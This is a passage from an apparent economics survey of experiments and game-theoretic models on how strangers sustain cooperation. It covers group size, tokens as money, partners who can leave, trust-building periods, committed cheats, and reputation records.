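All four players cooperated in 28 per cent of periods, all four cheated in 14 per cent, and in the remaining 58 per cent some cooperated while others cheated. Under contagion, the groups would instead have gone from full cooperation to a quick collapse. About 40 per cent of individual actions did not fit the contagion strategy.

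Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, found that individual behaviour varied a great deal. Only about one player in four behaved consistently with a strategy of permanent retaliation after the first act of cheating. Players did not get better at coordinating on cooperative strategies with experience, although some continued to cooperate systematically while others systematically cheated.

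When players had a choice, they punished as narrowly as they could. Those who saw everyone's actions without names became about 33 percentage points less likely to cooperate after their own partner cheated, but only about 10 points after cheating in the other pair. Those who also saw names mostly withheld cooperation from people who had cheated them personally, and largely ignored cheating against others. Groups that punished this way cooperated most, even though it is the weakest of the three threats.

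Camera and Casari suggest that people dislike harming those who have done nothing wrong. Simplicity probably matters less, since keeping track of who cheated is more complicated than cheating everyone. They also suspect that players doubted that a single act of cheating would spread through the whole group, a doubt that would weaken contagion as a deterrent.

There was little sign of amnesties either. Cooperation did not return to its earlier level within a game after someone had cheated, even though everyone saw the random number that decided whether the game continued, and players could have used it as the public lottery in Ellison's scheme.

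### Larger groups and stronger temptations

A similar experiment at the University of Pittsburgh had very different results. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) compared fixed pairs with anonymous random pairs in groups of 14 and 6. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents, and mutual cheating paid each 10. If one player cheated a cooperator, the cheater got 30 cents and the cooperator got nothing. In the standard notation, g = ℓ = 1, three times the figure in Camera and Casari's game, and δ was 0.9.

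In groups of 14, fixed pairs cooperated 55 per cent of the time, rising from 46 per cent in the first half of a session to 63 per cent in the second. Random pairs cooperated only 7.5 per cent of the time, falling from 10.5 per cent in the first half to 4.5 per cent in the second. In groups of six, random pairs cooperated 14.9 per cent of the time. First-round cooperation in the groups of 14 was similar, at 48 per cent for fixed pairs and 43 per cent for random pairs, so the later gap came from what players learned.

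Duffy and Ochs also switched some groups between fixed and random pairing halfway through. People who had learned to cooperate with a fixed partner stopped almost immediately when the computer began to pair them at random, and people who had been cheating under random pairing started cooperating once they had a fixed partner.

Camera and Casari point to three differences in design to explain why strangers cooperated so much more in their laboratory than in the other: their players had less to gain by cheating, could expect a longer game and were in smaller groups. To test the effect of group size, they ran an extra version with 14 players per group and the same payoffs and δ. Cooperation in that version was 23.6 per cent.

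The table compares the four anonymous versions. The fifth column gives the minimum δ at which contagion would deter a first act of cheating, calculated in the same way as the 0.443.

| Experiment | Group size | g | Actual δ | Required δ | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 23.6% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 14.9% |
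| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 7.5% |

In every row the actual δ is high enough for honest trade to be an equilibrium. Yet cooperation falls steadily as the required δ approaches the actual one. Four observations cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the theory's thresholds predict behavior poorly when the actual δ is close to the required one, and that strangers need a δ well above the threshold to cooperate.

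Group size seems to explain a good part of the gap, since moving from 4 players to 14 cut cooperation by more than half. That comparison is imperfect because the groups of 14 played only one game and had no chance to improve. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the payoffs and the shorter games. In each exchange, a player who tries cooperating gives up 5 for the chance of an extra 15 in one experiment, and 10 for the chance of an extra 10 in the other. Camera and Casari's players also met new people in every game, whereas Duffy and Ochs kept each group together for a whole session, so anyone who had been let down in one game faced the same people in the next.

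Most of the Pittsburgh students were willing to cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 players how many of the other 13 people in the room would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single exchange. Fourteen said they would never cooperate, and the other 28 gave an average of about eight. But once the repeated games began, even these 28 cooperated only 6.5 per cent of the time, because too few others were cooperating. A few players tried again at the start of each new game and then gave up. Telling players what their partner had done in the previous round raised cooperation only to about 17 per cent.

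### Size without temptation

One experiment appears to contradict all this. In *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, Artinger and Vulkan (2016) found that cooperation stayed between 66 and 72 per cent in groups of 4 to 100 people. Each of 135 participants decided online whether to invest £5 in a group project. Investors made a profit if more than two thirds of the other members invested, and lost money otherwise. People who did not invest got nothing from the project, whatever the others did.

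In this game, a participant who expected enough others to invest did best by investing too, so the only obstacle was doubt about the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player can gain by cheating a cooperator. Artinger and Vulkan's participants also made just one decision for each group size and learned nothing about the results until the end. Duffy and Ochs's players were fairly trusting in the first round too, but became less so with experience. The online experiment therefore shows that merely being told a group is large does not put people off cooperating, but it provides little evidence about whether they would go on cooperating after others had cheated them.

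A better test holds the payoffs and information constant while the group grows. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and trust among strangers*, did this with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 32. In each pair, one player could help the other by giving up 6 points so that the partner gained 12. Chance decided who could help each period, so a player who helped had to rely on another player to return the help later. Everyone could see what share of the group had helped.

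If all players stopped helping after a single refusal, a player who refused would gain 6 immediately and lose an average of 3 in every later period. Helping is then worthwhile for any group size if δ is at least two thirds, and δ was 0.93 in the experiment. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, report that cooperation still fell with group size, from 70.7 per cent in fixed pairs to 49.1 per cent in groups of four, and further in groups of 8 and 32. They attribute the decline partly to the difficulty of getting a larger, more varied group to settle on the same rule.

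### Tokens as a record of help

The same researchers then gave some groups worthless tokens that nobody could exchange for money. A player who needed help could offer a token for it, and a potential helper could make help conditional on receiving one. Players were free to ignore the tokens, but they came to demand them for giving help and to hand them over for receiving it, and cooperation no longer fell as groups grew.

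A token can do this because it carries a little information about the past. The computer hands out some tokens at the start, but after that people usually get one by helping somebody. A stranger who offers a token has therefore probably helped someone and not yet used up the credit. The helper doesn't need to recognise the stranger or know whom the stranger helped. When the stranger hands over the token, the credit passes to the helper.

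The token system also punishes refusals to help. In one version of the game, players alternate between needing help and being able to give it. In a large group, a helper gives up 6 and the recipient gains 15. A player who refuses to help saves 6 now but earns no token, so next period the player has nothing to offer and goes without help worth 15. Helping is therefore worthwhile if 15δ ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 0.4. The threshold is the same when everyone stops helping after any refusal, but with tokens the loss falls mainly on the person who refused, and the rest of the group can keep helping one another.

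A token is a cruder record than a list of names and past actions. Someone without one may be a cheat, or may have been willing to help but met only people who had nothing to offer. Tokens also don't raise the highest level of cooperation possible in theory, since players could achieve full cooperation without them by helping everyone until somebody refused. Bigoni and colleagues therefore think tokens help by making it easier to predict what a stranger will do. *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange* (Camera and Casari, 2014) supports this explanation. In its experiment, people adopted tokens even in a game where trading with them was in theory less efficient than a norm of helping. Without tokens, a regular exchange of help did not emerge.

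Camera and colleagues add an evolutionary model in which people follow a mixture of strategies and the more profitable ones spread. In the model, cooperation collapses without tokens and is stable with them. This result fits Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition that committed cheats must earn less than everyone else, since a person who never helps soon runs out of tokens.

But the experiments avoided a problem that traders in the forest would still face. When one player offered a token for help and the other accepted, the computer carried out both halves of the exchange at once, so neither could take the other's half and withhold their own. If the collector had to leave a token in one place and hope to find a full bag in another, the dealer could still cheat. The software also prevented anyone from forging tokens. The experiments show that tokens can replace memory of past exchanges when something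 else, such as a face-to-face sale or an escrow agent, secures the present one.

### Choosing between a partner and a crowd

People outside the laboratory can often choose how widely to trade. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2019), in *Partners or Strangers?*, gave 384 students a version of this choice. Help was worth more in a large group than in a fixed pair, which represented the gains from specialisation in a wider market. If everyone helped, a large group would create 50 per cent more surplus than the same number of people in pairs. If fewer than two thirds helped, the large group would do worse than pairs who always helped each other.

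The students first played four games, alternating between pairs and groups of 12. They then voted on whether to play the fifth game in pairs or groups of 12, and the sixth in pairs or groups of 24. The majority's choice applied to everybody in the session. Students could not choose the members of their group, so cooperators could not move away from cheats or exclude them, which is how cooperators have done well in larger groups in other experiments.

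Without tokens, students were reluctant to choose the large group. When they ended up in one, cooperation collapsed and they created less surplus than in pairs, despite the higher rewards on offer. Large groups did better than pairs only where tokens were available and players had settled into trading them for help.

The students' caution resembles the theoretical advice to deal within small circles when a large society may contain cheats, although it came from playing only a few games. The evidence that money widens cooperation is still fairly thin. Much of it comes from one team using variants of one game, and Bigoni and colleagues note a failed attempt to replicate Duffy and Puzzello's related result on money and efficient trade.

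## Partners who are free to leave

Unlike most traders, the students in that vote could not leave a partner who had cheated them, though they could choose the size of their group. In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) describe an example from India's suburban railways that they know only by anecdote. Commuters who travelled without tickets paid a monthly premium to an informal insurer, who reimbursed their fines when an inspector caught them. An insurer could refuse to pay and look for new customers, and the commuter could then look for another insurer.

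As García and van Veelen (2024) point out, the freedom to leave lets victims escape cheats, but it also lets cheats avoid punishment. In a fixed pair, the victim of a committed cheat gets 10 a month indefinitely. But a cheat who can leave never has to accept less than a newcomer gets with a new partner, so the worst a victim can do is end the partnership.

### Why trust cannot be immediate

Suppose that society is so large that contagion would never reach a cheat in time. Each trader is still active next month with probability γ, which plays the role of δ. For now, assume that partners become inactive at the same time. They exchange bags every month until that happens or one walks away. Anyone without a partner finds one immediately. New partners know nothing about each other's past, so nobody can turn down a person for having a bad record, and a cheat who changes partners doesn't need to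 change names.

In the rescaled payoffs, a cheat who takes 30 from one trusting partner after another earns 1 + g a month. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) proves that if every new pair starts with full bags, no rule for later months can deter this. No reward for staying can match 1 + g, since that is the most anyone can earn in a month. So in any equilibrium, at least some people must start a new partnership by cheating.

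At the other extreme, everyone leaving an empty bag and walking away is an equilibrium, but a few newcomers can upset it if they leave an empty bag in the first month, stay if their partner is willing, and leave full bags from the second month on. Like everyone else, they get 0 when paired with a cheat, but they get 1 a month with one another after the first month, so they earn more on average and their way of trading can spread. It spreads less easily among cheats who stay with their partners, because the newcomers' first full bag then goes to someone who leaves an empty one.

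### A waiting period for every new pair

The newcomers' month of empty bags is a trust-building period. More generally, new partners can leave empty bags for T months and full bags after that, and either walks away as soon as the other breaks the pattern. Wolitzky credits Datta (1993) and Kranton (1996) with first showing that such an arrangement can sustain cooperation in most periods.

A trader who has finished waiting gets 1 a month. Cheating brings an extra g today, but the cheat then has to find a new partner and go through T months at 0 before getting 1 again. Allowing for the chance of no longer being active, cheating does not pay if

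g ≤ γ + γ² + … + γ^T.

Adding up the series turns this into the condition in Wolitzky's survey:

**γ^(T+1) ≤ γ − (1 − γ)g**.

No other deviation makes a trader better off. A trader who leaves a full bag during the waiting period loses ℓ and the partner, and one who ends the partnership early has to start the waiting period again.

Take γ = 0.95. With g = 1/3, a single month is enough: the cheat gains 5 in the forest trade and then gives up 15 with a probability of 95 per cent. With g = 3, three months of waiting would cost the cheat only 2.71, which is less than the gain, but four months cost 3.52. Newcomers' payoffs, averaged over their trading lives, are γ^T, or 0.95 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. (Wolitzky prints the exponent as T + 1, but the survey's own definition of the average gives T.)

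| Gain from cheating (g) | Months of waiting | Average payoff if partners stop trading together | Average payoff if they stop independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | Cooperation impossible |

The last column uses the model of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, in which one partner may stop trading while the other carries on. The remaining partner then has to go through the waiting period again, although nobody cheated. The condition is the same except that γ² replaces γ, because the partnership continues only if both partners are still active. When g = 10, no waiting period is long enough to deter cheating.

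Traders who can leave need more patience than a fixed pair. The condition approaches the fixed pair's g ≤ γ/(1 − γ) only as T grows without limit, and by then hardly any cooperation is left. Very patient traders, though, need to wait only slightly more than g months, a small part of a long trading life. At γ = 0.99 and g = 3, they still wait four months, but the average payoff rises to 0.96.

### Other ways to make a new start costly

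Waiting deters cheats because they lose something by starting again, and other losses can deter them too. The cheat gains g now and would bear the loss next month, if still active, so the loss must be at least g/γ. With g = 1/3 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.35, or about 5.3 in the forest trade. A whole month of empty bags is a loss of 15, nearly three times as much as necessary.

New partners could therefore exchange gifts and trade honestly from the first day. Carmichael and MacLeod (1997) explained ceremonial gifts this way, and Ghosh and Ray mention expensive engagement rings and lavish business dinners as examples. The gifts must be wasteful, because if each cost the giver 10 and was worth 10 to the recipient, a cheat could start again with a new partner without losing anything. If each gift costs 10 but is worth only 4.7 to the recipient, each partner loses 5.3 by starting a partnership. The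 average payoff is then 0.98 when g = 1/3 and 0.84 when g = 3, compared with 0.95 and 0.81 from waiting.

Ghosh and Ray prove that partners can do as well by starting small as with the best gifts, and that no other arrangement of this kind can do better. If the gains from trade and from cheating both shrink in proportion to the size of the bag, partners with g = 1/3 should exchange about 65 per cent of a full bag in the first month and full bags afterwards. With g = 3, they should exchange nothing for three months, 64 per cent of a full bag in the fourth, and full bags from the fifth. Datta applied the idea to lenders and borrowers who might default, and showed that under the best arrangement the relationship never becomes less valuable as it goes on.

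In the model of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), the threat of unemployment deters shirking. Firms dismiss workers they catch shirking. Dismissed workers lose out because firms pay enough to make working better than being unemployed, and finding another job takes time. In Ghosh and Ray's version for two equal partners, suppose that a trader without a partner finds one in any given month with probability α. Partners can then cooperate immediately if γ(1 − α) ≥ g/(1 + g), which is the fixed-pair condition with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − α). At γ = 0.95, α can be as high as 0.74 when g = 1/3 but only 0.21 when g = 3.

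Prejudice can have the same effect as a slow search. If people form lasting partnerships only within their own ethnic group or caste, they have fewer potential partners, so each partner is harder to replace. Ghosh and Ray call it a paradox that such barriers to cooperation can support it.

Cheating can also be deterred when people follow different rules. In a numerical example by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, nearly nine in ten of the people looking for a partner leave a full bag at once, and the rest leave an empty bag first. When the two kinds meet, the one who left a full bag loses it and the partnership ends. When two of the same kind meet, they stay together. The risk of a bad match keeps settled partners honest, even though most new pairs trade honestly from the start. Average payoffs are about 0.99, compared with 0.90 if everyone waits one month.

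The temptation to cheat in that example is small (g is about 0.09). At g = ℓ = 1/3 and the same γ, people who open with an empty bag always do better than those who open with a full one, so the two rules cannot coexist. Zhang, Fan and colleagues report a similar lasting mixture of cooperators and cheats when people can leave a partner who cheats, in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*.

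Partners can also stay together after one of them cheats. Vesely and Yang (2013) construct conventions under which the cheater compensates the victim by cooperating more later, so neither has to find a new partner.

### Why a few cheats can help

Any two people who have just met would prefer to skip the waiting and the gifts. They can safely trade in full from the first day as long as everyone else insists on both, because a cheat who leaves will still face them with the next partner. But every other pair can reason the same way, and if they all skip the waiting and the gifts, a cheat loses nothing by leaving and cooperation collapses. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium only when people decide individually, without agreeing as a pair to deviate from it.

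Ghosh and Ray (1996) found that this problem can be solved if some of the people looking for a partner always cheat. A trader who walks out on an honest partner may then meet several cheats before finding another honest one. This search punishes the trader for leaving, and no pair can agree to skip it.

Suppose that a fraction π of those looking for a partner are honest as long as they gain by it, and the rest are committed cheats. Someone who cheats a new partner every month gets 1 + g from the honest ones and nothing from the others, or π(1 + g) on average. A lasting partnership yields 1 a month. Honest trade from the first day is therefore possible only if π(1 + g) is below 1. For g = 1/3, this means that more than a quarter of the people looking for a partner must be cheats. Because an honest trader also risks losing ℓ at every first meeting, the exact minimum share of cheats is slightly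 higher, at 27 per cent for γ = 0.95 and ℓ = 1/3. The share of cheats also has an upper limit, above which leaving a full bag for a stranger is too risky.

Cheats can make up 27 per cent of the available partners even when they are rare in the population, because they are always looking for a new partner while most honest traders have already settled down. If partners stop trading together, as in the first model, cheats need to be only about 2.4 per cent of the population to reach that share. Honest newcomers then average 0.98, more than the 0.95 they would get by waiting a month in a society with no cheats.

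This is nearly the reverse of what happens when traders have to change partners every month, where one committed cheat in a hundred was enough to ruin cooperation in a large anonymous society. When traders can keep their partners, an honest trader who finds another can stay and no longer deals with the cheats, apart from the threat of having to face them again.

Cheats also give each pair its own reason to start small. A lender who doesn't know whether a new client will repay would choose to begin with a small loan even if no custom required it. Ghosh and Ray prove that, when there are enough committed cheats, the first exchange that suits each pair best is also best for honest traders as a group. If there are too few cheats, each pair is so confident that it wants to begin with a large exchange, and cooperation breaks down again. The proof assumes that people are either patient or interested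 only in today's gain. With many degrees of patience, the results are still partly conjecture.

The same logic suggests that improving a market can do harm. Wolitzky cites another 1996 paper in which Kranton argued that the growth of market exchange can undermine personal relationships by making life without a partner more attractive. In the search model with g = 3 and γ = 0.95, partnerships survive if a trader has a 20 per cent chance of finding a new partner each month but not if the chance is 30 per cent.

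Whether this happens in practice depends on who moves to the new market. Court-enforced contracts weaken informal partnerships by giving partners a better alternative, but they may also draw away the people whom nobody would trust without a court. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of post-Soviet economies by Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002), who found that trust in business partners rose as courts became more reliable.

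### Leaving a partner in the laboratory

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, tested the effect of threatening to leave separately from that of cheaters seeking new partners to exploit. At the University of Pittsburgh, 291 people ran joint ventures in pairs. Each partner privately chose whether to make an effort, which cost $1, and both saw only whether the venture succeeded. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time if both made an effort, 50 per cent if one did and 10 per cent if neither did. On the usual scale, g was about 0.9 and ℓ about 1.25, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another.

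In most versions, either partner could end the venture. Both then received a fixed sum for each remaining round and could not look for a new partner until the next game. The table compares the three main versions. Wilson and Wu count separated partners as not cooperating.

| Payment per round after leaving | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in rounds 1 to 5 | Cooperation in fifth round | Partnerships intact in rounds 2 to 5 |
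|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving not possible | 48.5% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 100% |
| $0.75 | 62.8% | 56.9% | 51.2% | 97.0% |
| $1.25 | 60.2% | 47.2% | 36.8% | 75.8% |

Two partners who made no effort earned $1.15 each on average, so leaving for $0.75 was a costly way to punish someone. People rarely left, but cooperation was much higher than when nobody could leave. When leaving paid $1.25, people started out almost as cooperative, but so many partnerships ended that by the fifth round cooperation had fallen to about the same level as when nobody could leave.

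How the money was divided after a separation mattered even more. When the partner who left first got $1.25 and the other got $0.75, the vast majority left at the first opportunity. When an arbitrator gave the larger sum to the more cooperative partner, cooperation was higher than in any other version. But this arbitrator was a computer program that knew who had made an effort and could impose the division. A private arbitrator could do the same only with good evidence and control of the partnership's money.

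In *Flexibility and Reputation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Honhon and Hyndman (2020) let players who left a partner find a new one, as the theory assumes. Players got 40 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 50 and the cooperator 12, so g = 2/3. After each round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing. Cooperation was highest in fixed pairs, lower when players could leave, and lowest under random pairing. When players knew nothing about one another's past, cooperation was about 66 per cent in fixed pairs and 39 per cent when either partner could leave.

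In another version, partners could separate only if both agreed, and cooperation was 49 per cent. The difference is in the direction one would expect if some cheats had been escaping punishment, but three sessions of each version are too few to rule out chance.

Players who could leave freely almost never left a partner after both had cooperated. When one had cheated, 44 per cent of pairs split up. For the rest of the game, those who split up earned 13 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 42.5 per cent for those who stayed together after one had cheated and 97 per cent for those who stayed after both had cooperated. Some of this gap probably reflects differences between the pairs that split up and those that didn't. Still, it fits Ghosh and Ray's account, in which the people looking for partners include so many cheats that a good partner is worth keeping.

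People may also leave too readily. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) studied two-person projects in which participants had imperfect information about each other. When leaving was easy, people left more often than was good for them, partly because they overestimated the chance their partner was about to leave and didn't want to be left alone in the project. Participants did better overall when leaving was difficult.

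### Do people start cautiously?

The laboratory evidence does not show people starting with a waiting period. In Wilson and Wu's experiment, cooperation was highest in the first round and then declined. This doesn't contradict the theory. A player who left got a fixed payment and could not cheat someone new, so immediate cooperation could be an equilibrium. Honhon and Hyndman's game is closer to the theory's setting because cheats could move on to new partners. It produced stable cooperative pairs alongside a poor pool of available partners, which looks more like the models with mixed strategies or committed cheats than like a society in which everyone waits.

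In both experimental games, players could only cooperate fully or cheat, so the only way to be careful with a new partner was to start by cheating. In ordinary trade, a buyer who is unsure about a new supplier can place a small order instead.

Gradual starts also appear outside the laboratory. Ghosh and Ray cite Aleem's 1990 study of moneylenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan, who gave new clients a small "testing loan". Checking a borrower's background there was extremely expensive, and interest rates within the district ranged from 80 to 200 per cent. Studies in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that terms improved as business relationships grew older. When political violence in Kenya disrupted the supply of roses, exporters cut deliveries to all their clients, but less for long-standing ones.

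The theory predicts these patterns, but they don't show that the purpose of starting gradually is to stop cheats from moving on. A lender who only wanted to learn whether a client was reliable would also begin with a small loan and increase it after each repayment. The Kenyan exporters may have protected their oldest clients because those relationships were worth the most, whether or not new ones were costly to start.

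If traders start slowly partly to learn about a stranger, any information from previous partners should shorten the process. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* examines the case where a trader who has reached the cooperative stage can get a letter from their current partner to show the next one. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but its existence alone lets new partners start cooperating sooner.

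## Strangers who can see each other's past conduct

A reference letter covers one earlier partnership. Someone who rents a flat for a weekend or buys a used camera doesn't want a partnership, so honesty in such trades has to depend on what strangers can find out about each other. Suppose a society is so large that no two traders ever meet twice, and contagion would never reach a cheat in time. Every month each trader meets a new partner, and each sees the other's record before they exchange bags. As before, a trader is still active next month with probability γ.

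Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, distinguish first-order records, which depend only on a trader's own actions, from second-order records, which also show what the partner did in the same exchange. They count eBay's ratings as first-order because users learn nothing about how a trader's past partners behaved. They count Airbnb's as second-order because users can also look up the feedback a trader left about those partners.

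### Punishers who look like cheats

For records to deter cheating, traders must leave full bags for people with good records and empty bags for people with bad ones. But an empty bag left for a cheat looks the same on a first-order record as one left for an honest partner, so traders cannot use the record to tell punishment from cheating (the justification problem).

Take a trade in which cheating an honest partner gains 0.5 (g) and leaving a full bag for a cheat loses 0.2 (ℓ). Let R be the future gain, measured in today's payoffs, from having a full bag recorded today. A trader who meets an honest partner will cooperate only if R is at least 0.5. A trader who meets a cheat will punish only if R is at most 0.2, because otherwise protecting the record is worth more than the 0.2 lost. A full bag is recorded the same way in both cases, so R would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.2 at once,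 which is impossible.

| Reward for a full bag on the record (R) | Best action against an honest partner | Best action against a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Cheat | Cheat |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Cheat | Cooperate |
| Above 0.5 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the middle row, traders do the opposite of what the society needs. If the two numbers were swapped, so that g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.5, a reward between 0.2 and 0.5 would make traders cooperate with honest partners and punish cheats.

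Whether g or ℓ is larger depends on the trade. They are equal in the forest trade. Hofstadter's own numbers for the bags give g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so that exchange has the justification problem. Cartels that limit output also have it in the usual case, where extra output earns less when rivals are overproducing too. For two shops tempted to undercut each other's prices, ℓ is generally larger.

Clark and colleagues prove that when g is at least as large as ℓ, the only strict equilibrium with first-order records is for everyone to always cheat, however long traders live. In a strict equilibrium, every trader strictly prefers the action that the equilibrium prescribes. If two traders with identical records cooperate when they meet, the reward for a full bag must exceed g, and therefore ℓ, so traders with that record will cooperate with anybody, including cheats. If they cheat each other, the reward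 must be below ℓ, and therefore below g, so traders with that record will cheat anybody. Either way, traders' behavior depends only on their own records. Nobody's record then affects how others treat them, so nobody has a reason to protect it, and everybody cheats.

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reach a similar result with a different argument. In their model, traders see a few randomly chosen past actions of each new partner, and a small share of the population follows fixed habits regardless of incentives. Someone who has often cheated will probably cheat again. When g is larger than ℓ, a trader gains less by cheating such a person than by cheating someone honest, so if traders cooperate with anyone, they cooperate with the people who have the worst records. A trader who always cheats then does better than any trader who sometimes cooperates. Heller and Mohlin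 conclude that universal cheating is the only stable outcome if people act only on what they see of their partner. If people can also consider their own history and the date, the result rules out only full cooperation.

When ℓ is larger than g, Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can last if traders see at least two of a partner's past actions. Traders cooperate if they see no cheating, sometimes cheat if they see one instance, and cheat if they see two or more. If they see only one past action, g must also be no more than 1. Clark and colleagues allow for errors in the records and find stricter conditions. Either ℓ must exceed g by a wide enough margin, or g must be small. When g is large, some traders must also have records at which they cooperate even with known cheats, because otherwise too many people end up with permanently bad records.

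### Honesty out of indifference

The impossibility result does not cover equilibria in which traders are indifferent between cooperating and cheating. Takahashi (2010) showed in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* that such equilibria can sustain cooperation with first-order records alone.

Suppose that traders in the forest trade leave a full bag for anyone whose last bag was full. For anyone whose last bag was empty, they leave an empty bag 26 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.95, a trader who leaves an empty bag saves 5 today but has a 26 per cent chance of missing out on a bag worth 20 next month, an expected loss also worth 5 today. Every trader is therefore indifferent between leaving a full bag and an empty one, whoever the partner is, and has no reason to break the rule. If g and ℓ differ, the temptation to cheat depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate.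 Under rules of this kind, that likelihood depends only on the trader's own record, so future partners who see a long enough record can adjust the reward to match.

However, nobody has a positive reason to follow the rule. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a record costs even a tiny amount. An indifferent trader gains nothing by knowing the partner's past, so nobody looks, and cheats go unpunished. Awaya restores cooperation by letting traders talk. Heller and Mohlin find that a few people with fixed habits are enough to upset such equilibria, except in the borderline case where g equals ℓ. Real traders also differ slightly in what a full bag costs them, so very few would be exactly indifferent. It seems safer to treat first-order records as insufficient in trades where g is larger than ℓ and the only way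 to punish is to cheat.

### Good and bad standing

Adding the partner's action to each entry solves the justification problem. Suppose every trader starts in good standing and loses it by leaving an empty bag for someone who left a full one. Two traders in good standing exchange full bags. If either is in bad standing, both leave empty bags.

A trader in good standing who cheats another gains g once and receives only empty bags afterwards. The threshold for γ is therefore the same as for a fixed pair, which is one third when g = 0.5, even though no two traders ever meet again. A trader who meets someone in bad standing also does best to follow the rule and hand over an empty bag, since this saves ℓ and the record will show that both bags were empty.

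To judge whether a trader was right to leave an empty bag, a later trader needs to know only what the partner did in that exchange. The empty bag was right if the partner deserved it by being in bad standing, and people in bad standing always leave empty bags themselves. Such records therefore don't need to trace how the partner had treated others, whether those others deserved it, and so on back.

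Clark and colleagues use a harsher rule in their proof because the rule has to work in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. If only one bag in an exchange is full, both traders lose good standing, including the victim. The forest trade doesn't need this, since victims who recognise a cheat don't want to leave a full bag anyway.

If records contain mistakes, permanent bad standing is a poor rule, just as permanent retaliation is in a fixed pair that has accidents. Clark and colleagues therefore let traders regain good standing after a fixed number of exchanges in which both bags are empty. In the forest trade at γ = 0.95, one such exchange is enough to deter cheating, since a cheat gains 5 and then loses about 15. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, about 1 per cent of traders are in bad standing at any time, and about 98 per cent of exchanges are honest on both sides. The general theorem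 holds when traders live long and errors are rare.

Committed cheats do much less damage here than in a large anonymous society. In the forest trade, a committed cheat who can never regain good standing receives one full bag and then none, for an average payoff of about 0.07 at γ = 0.95. If one trader in a hundred is a committed cheat, honest traders lose a bag only to cheats who have just arrived and still have clean records, which happens in about one exchange in 2,000.

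Everything so far assumes that partners see a complete record. In Heller and Mohlin's model, they see only a few past exchanges, and showing both sides' actions supports cooperation only if g is less than (1 + ℓ)/2. The trade with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.2 meets this condition, since the limit is 0.6, but Hofstadter's bags do not, since g is 1 and the limit is 0.75. Above the limit, deterrence requires new partners to retaliate more than half the time against people seen cheating. Most of those seen leaving an empty bag for a cooperator would then be ordinary traders punishing someone for an earlier offence. A new partner would have little reason to expect an empty bag from them, and so little reason to retaliate.

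Heller and Mohlin find that a record works better if it leaves out some of this context. If it shows only how a trader treated partners who cooperated, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma. Traders can then punish cheats without leaving a trace that a later partner might misread.

### Refusing to deal

Most people who learn that a seller has a bad record buy from someone else rather than cheat the seller. Clark and colleagues show that when people have this option, even a first-order record, which covers only a person's own past actions, is enough to deter cheating.

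Suppose either trader can refuse the exchange, which gives both 0.1. The record still shows only the trader's own actions, which are now a full bag, an empty bag or a refusal. Only an empty bag counts against a trader. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.2, a trader who meets someone with a bad record does best to refuse, since 0.1 is more than anyone can get from a partner who leaves an empty bag. Nobody gains by refusing a partner with a good record, since honest trade gives each trader 1, so refusals need no justification. A trader who cheats gains 0.5 once and loses 0.9 a month from then on, so traders stay honest if γ is at least 0.36.

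Clark and colleagues call refusal an unprofitable punishment because it hurts the person refused, but nobody is tempted to use it on a cooperator. Handing over an empty bag doesn't qualify, because people are tempted to do that to cooperators. Clark and colleagues connect the result to a dispute among students of human evolution. Boyd, Bowles, Gintis and others have argued that cooperation lasts only if people want to punish cheats even at a loss to themselves, partly because others may mistake a punisher for a cheat. Baumard and Guala reply that people mostly just avoid cheats. The model supports Baumard and Guala to the extent that people can do this, but often they can't, as when neighbours share a well.

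Refusing to trade with someone who has a bad record also has to be in a trader's own interest. In the model it is, because such a person is certain to cheat. The next problem arises when people with bad records would behave well.

### How long a bad mark should last

Lenders want to refuse people who have defaulted, but permanent exclusion is a harsh penalty for what may have been bad luck. In *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) show that the compromise of keeping defaults on record for a few years fails if the record gives the exact date of each default.

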